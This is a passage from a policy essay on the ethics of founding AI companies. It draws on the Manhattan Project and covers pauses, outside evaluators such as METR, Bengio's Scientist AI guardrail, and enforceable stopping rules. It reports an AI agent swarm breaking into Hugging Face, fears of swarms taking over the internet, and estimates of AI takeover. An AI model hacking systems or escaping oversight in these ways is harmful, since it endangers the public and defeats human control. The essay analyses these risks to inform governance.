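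Rotblat's resignation didn't stop the bomb, and because he had to keep his reasons secret, it couldn't influence his colleagues as Glover hoped a refusal on principle would. Coxon, by contrast, could explain his resignation to millions of people. Resigning did free Rotblat to spend the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, work for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### What Saunders took from it

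While he worked on alignment at OpenAI, Saunders used to imagine himself as a 1940s physicist who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler and then watched the bombing of Hiroshima. He notes that there were plausible consequentialist arguments for both building and using the bomb. So he came up with eight principles meant to protect him even if his own reasoning was wrong or someone had misled him.

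| Principle | The atomic bomb | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Seek the broadest legitimate authority | Most of Congress didn't know about the project | Consult the public, other countries and people with nothing to gain |
| Impose serious risks only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit | Physicists could calculate some of the dangers | Benefits should perhaps be ten times the costs, and outsiders should check |
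| Have an exit strategy | Work continued after the German threat had gone | Write down in advance what would end the race |
| Know how close your rivals are | The Allies might have learned sooner that Germany was far behind | Gather facts about China rather than guess |
| Compare a rival's victory with the dangers of racing | The rival was Hitler | Some companies are more responsible, but perhaps not by much |
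| Seriously try alternatives | Saboteurs attacked Germany's heavy-water supply | Negotiate, or compete on safety and reliability |
| Don't give power to people nobody can hold to account | Scientists who proposed the bomb lost control of it | Require outside oversight of the companies |
| Notice when you can't keep to your principles | Rotblat left | Saunders left |

The principle about power comes from the experience of Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein, who warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In 1945 Szilárd organised a petition asking President Truman to announce surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. By Saunders's account, the petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the bomb project looked for evidence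 that Szilárd had broken the law.

Saunders began to think about his principles when OpenAI was drafting its safety framework. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated a "Critical" danger. When he and others objected, a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then promised not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk, but its chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Saunders eventually resigned. He later criticised Anthropic for persuading Californian legislators to remove plans for a new public body of AI experts from SB 1047.

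One weakness in the comparison with the bomb is that nuclear physicists had a well-tested theory, while AI researchers have nothing as good. Even so, the physicists were less certain than Saunders suggests. He says their calculations ruled out igniting the atmosphere beyond reasonable doubt, but one reader of his essay pointed out that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking until the day of the first test. Häggström notes that the physicists' report on the question ended by calling for further work, much as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did when it considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

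The AI companies' fear is better founded than the physicists' was by 1944, because Germany turned out not to be building a bomb, whereas an AI company's competitors publish their results. But Rotblat's plan depended on deterrence, and having a safe AGI wouldn't prevent an accident with someone else's. The scientists also had a last chance to argue about the bomb's use, since it would do nothing until someone decided to drop it, and the makers of a misaligned AGI might not get that chance.

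The scientists could also have quit. Saunders doesn't think a frontier company can realistically quit, or that quitting would help. He suggests instead that the company stop making its models more intelligent and work on making them more reliable, so that it still has something to sell.

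## What can a worried person do instead?

Saunders was advising companies that already exist. A worried person who hasn't founded one can campaign for everyone to slow down, test AI systems from outside, work on a safer kind of AI, take a job at an existing developer, or help in small ways while living an ordinary life. Any of these could backfire, as founding a company could, and there is little evidence that most of them work.

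### Asking everyone to stop

MIRI's founders wanted to build a friendly superintelligence, but MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and now campaigns for nobody to build one. Its top objective, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. MIRI still does some alignment research, but doubts that this research can succeed in time unless governments act. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and wants researchers to work on narrower systems, such as ones for cancer research.

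A halt that covered every developer would work no matter who was ahead, but one that covered only some would hand the lead to the rest. Enforcing a halt would also give governments broad power over computing, and a long one could create an overhang, in which chips and ideas accumulate and AI capabilities jump when the halt ends. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 showed that competitors can hold back together, but unlike AI developers, they had not committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

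*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI workers to the US government, asked for less. The signers wanted tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz notes that they included senior executives, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Asking for such tools is easier than promising to use them. But Anthropic had said in June that the main obstacle to a joint pause was checking that everyone complied, and the signers had tools for that sort of checking in mind.

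Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within six to 12 months, he feared, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

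1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Amodei didn't want training to stop, and he thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He wrote that looking for alignment problems in the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments could have spent the next three years learning to verify a slowdown. In 2026 his employees were still asking governments to start.

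By early December, evaluators were working inside Anthropic, but no government had limited the pace of AI development. The heads of the leading companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on audits. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei suggested that the government issue waivers.

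Congress is considering three serious bills, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider a draft called the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, and by Amodei's September estimate the swarm could arrive before then. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but lawmakers haven't agreed on what a law should contain and President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence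 permanently is the closest to MIRI's proposal.

The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of development, and recommends an international standards body instead. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose company has assessed AI risks for the US government, told Shapira that a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to make a deal only after an AI accident kills a great many people, and says nobody could yet verify that China was keeping to it.

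The companies have not visibly slowed much. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Later that month Amodei postponed the start of the company's next big training run by at least six weeks, to January, though smaller experiments would continue, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

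Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It matters which objection he holds more strongly, because if a pause is merely infeasible, he and MIRI could work together to make it feasible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely, suggest he wouldn't.

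### Checking the builders' work

Outside researchers can find dangers that a company has missed or would rather not discuss, without becoming another competitor. What they can find depends largely on what the company lets them see.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most generous so far. Since October, six of its staff have had company laptops, office space and internal tools, but they can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can redact information in a few predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

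METR's November report, which came from an earlier arrangement, is decent evidence that outside checking is worth having. It gave the public an independent measure of Anthropic's speed two weeks before the company sold them shares. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted, "We redacted a lot", including what was driving the speedup. He said that publishing this would show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean that nobody else can fully check METR's conclusion.

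An outside evaluator can also do harm by making a dangerous company look respectable. Evaluators are tempted to keep quiet about small problems to keep the access they need to find large ones. Mowshowitz adds that they have already received less access than employees, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A law could make evaluators less dependent on the companies for access. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies whether or not the companies wanted them there, and would test models before the companies used them, even internally.

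A worried person can do some research without anyone's permission. For example, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center is looking for a theoretical approach to alignment in case present methods fail completely. There is no finished theory so far, and a company may ignore one even if it is completed.

### A machine that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, thinks the danger comes from agency, meaning that a system pursues goals by acting in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI". One part would produce possible explanations for what it has observed and give each a probability. Another would answer questions by weighing those explanations. The Scientist AI would try to explain what people write rather than imitate or please them, and it would not use its answers to pursue a goal.

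Suppose a guardrail blocks any action by an AI agent that has more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and somebody asks a Scientist AI about the agent's next action. The theory it considers 90% likely gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and the theory it considers 10% likely gives a 60% chance. A system that used only the more likely theory would allow the action. Weighing both gives a chance of about 6%, so the guardrail would block it. Bengio hopes to use a Scientist AI to restrain the agents that companies build and to speed up science. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier backed DeepMind and Anthropic.

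A Scientist AI is close to the tool that Karnofsky wanted in 2012, and it has the same weakness. Anyone can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. It might also help someone make a virus, as Nielsen fears, even if it had no goals of its own. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so the case for the system's safety is theoretical. Nobody can be sure that a system trained to predict extremely well won't develop goals during training.

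Scientist AI is an alternative to building agents, but it is also another attempt by a worried person to build something very powerful because existing developers are doing it dangerously. A good enough Scientist AI would count as AGI, since explaining and predicting are a large part of intellectual work. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, Bengio's LawZero might help without leading the race. If the guardrail works, rivals can add it to their own systems, which would lower r in the entry test. LawZero would start to resemble the earlier companies if it needed the largest computers, or investors, or customers who prefer agents.

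### Taking the job, or giving it up

Someone who joins an existing developer adds to its staff but doesn't create another competitor. A safety researcher there can work on unreleased models and may be present when managers decide on a launch. This can backfire if the researcher makes the products better and the company faster, as happened with human feedback. A worried employee's presence can also reassure colleagues who might otherwise have objected.

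Joe Benton left an Anthropic safety team in September "to hold AI companies accountable". In an essay quoted by the Associated Press, he wrote that many safety researchers he knows feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

The July letter is some evidence that employees have influence when they act together, because their employers endorsed it and two months later their chief executives were talking about pacing. The letter can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Hugging Face attack had given those executives another reason. The evidence that resigning has influence is similarly mixed. Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience, and Amodei's first essay appeared four days later, but he gives other reasons for writing it and had probably started it already. An employee can also resign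 only once, and resigning works best for someone who knows something the public doesn't and is free to say it.

Christiano has tried most of these options. After his years at OpenAI, he ran safety at the US government's AI testing agency from 2024 to 2026. He now does outside research and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. In his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would bring roughly an even chance of an AI takeover. He thinks we should probably slow down now, until we have the security and governance to brake hard later. He could say this publicly while keeping a vote on OpenAI's safety practices, which is a better position than most employees will ever have. Reaching that position took him about a decade, part of which he spent on work that critics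 blame for ChatGPT.

### Helping a little

Most worried people will never work on AI, but they can still vote, write to a legislator, give money to a group they have researched, or learn enough to explain the subject to friends. These actions are unlikely to backfire, though a loud campaign can lead people to associate a good cause with one political party.

These things add up, like the beans taken by Glover's bandits. In a November 2026 exit poll, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some of them were no doubt thinking of electricity bills rather than the risk of extinction. But within weeks, politicians who had spoken vaguely about AI all year were introducing detailed bills.

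Helping a little also leaves room for the lasting abilities that Salamon wants people to keep. Soares, by contrast, hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. He puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 50%. Unless he means far above 50%, he has a good chance of growing old without the money, and not saving it doesn't make extinction less likely.

### What a builder should be able to show

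Some people may consider all this and still want to build. The arguments on both sides suggest what they should have ready before raising money.

One thing a worried person needs before building is a reason to think that nobody else can do what they plan to do. Believing that the others are careless is not enough, because every founder since 2015 has believed it. The builder should be able to name a precaution or design that existing developers have considered and rejected, explain why they will keep rejecting it, and say why joining one of them or publishing the idea wouldn't work. Bengio comes fairly close to meeting this standard with his plan for a machine that isn't an agent, because companies that make their money from agents have little reason to develop one.

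The plan also needs outside judgement from people who are free to say no. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Those requirements also make sense for judging the decision to start a company, but METR came to Anthropic five years after that decision. A founder could ask a dozen qualified people, including some who expect the project to do harm, to estimate how much safer it would be than its rivals and how much it would make those rivals hurry. The founder would publish the answers and abandon the project if most thought the total risk would rise. This would greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse, partly because it would be embarrassing.

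Finally, the builder needs a stopping rule that somebody else can enforce. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out a similar problem with the recent delay, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making its successors more capable, but safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research. It wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

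An enforceable rule would specify in advance which test results end a training run, and would give an outside body the legal power to judge the results and either stop the work or keep a large deposit from the company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration already approves releases in practice. But a model can do damage before release. Builders will object that a binding rule would let a rival without one take the lead. They could include an exception for when a dangerous rival is close behind, provided that the outside body, not the company, decides when it applies.
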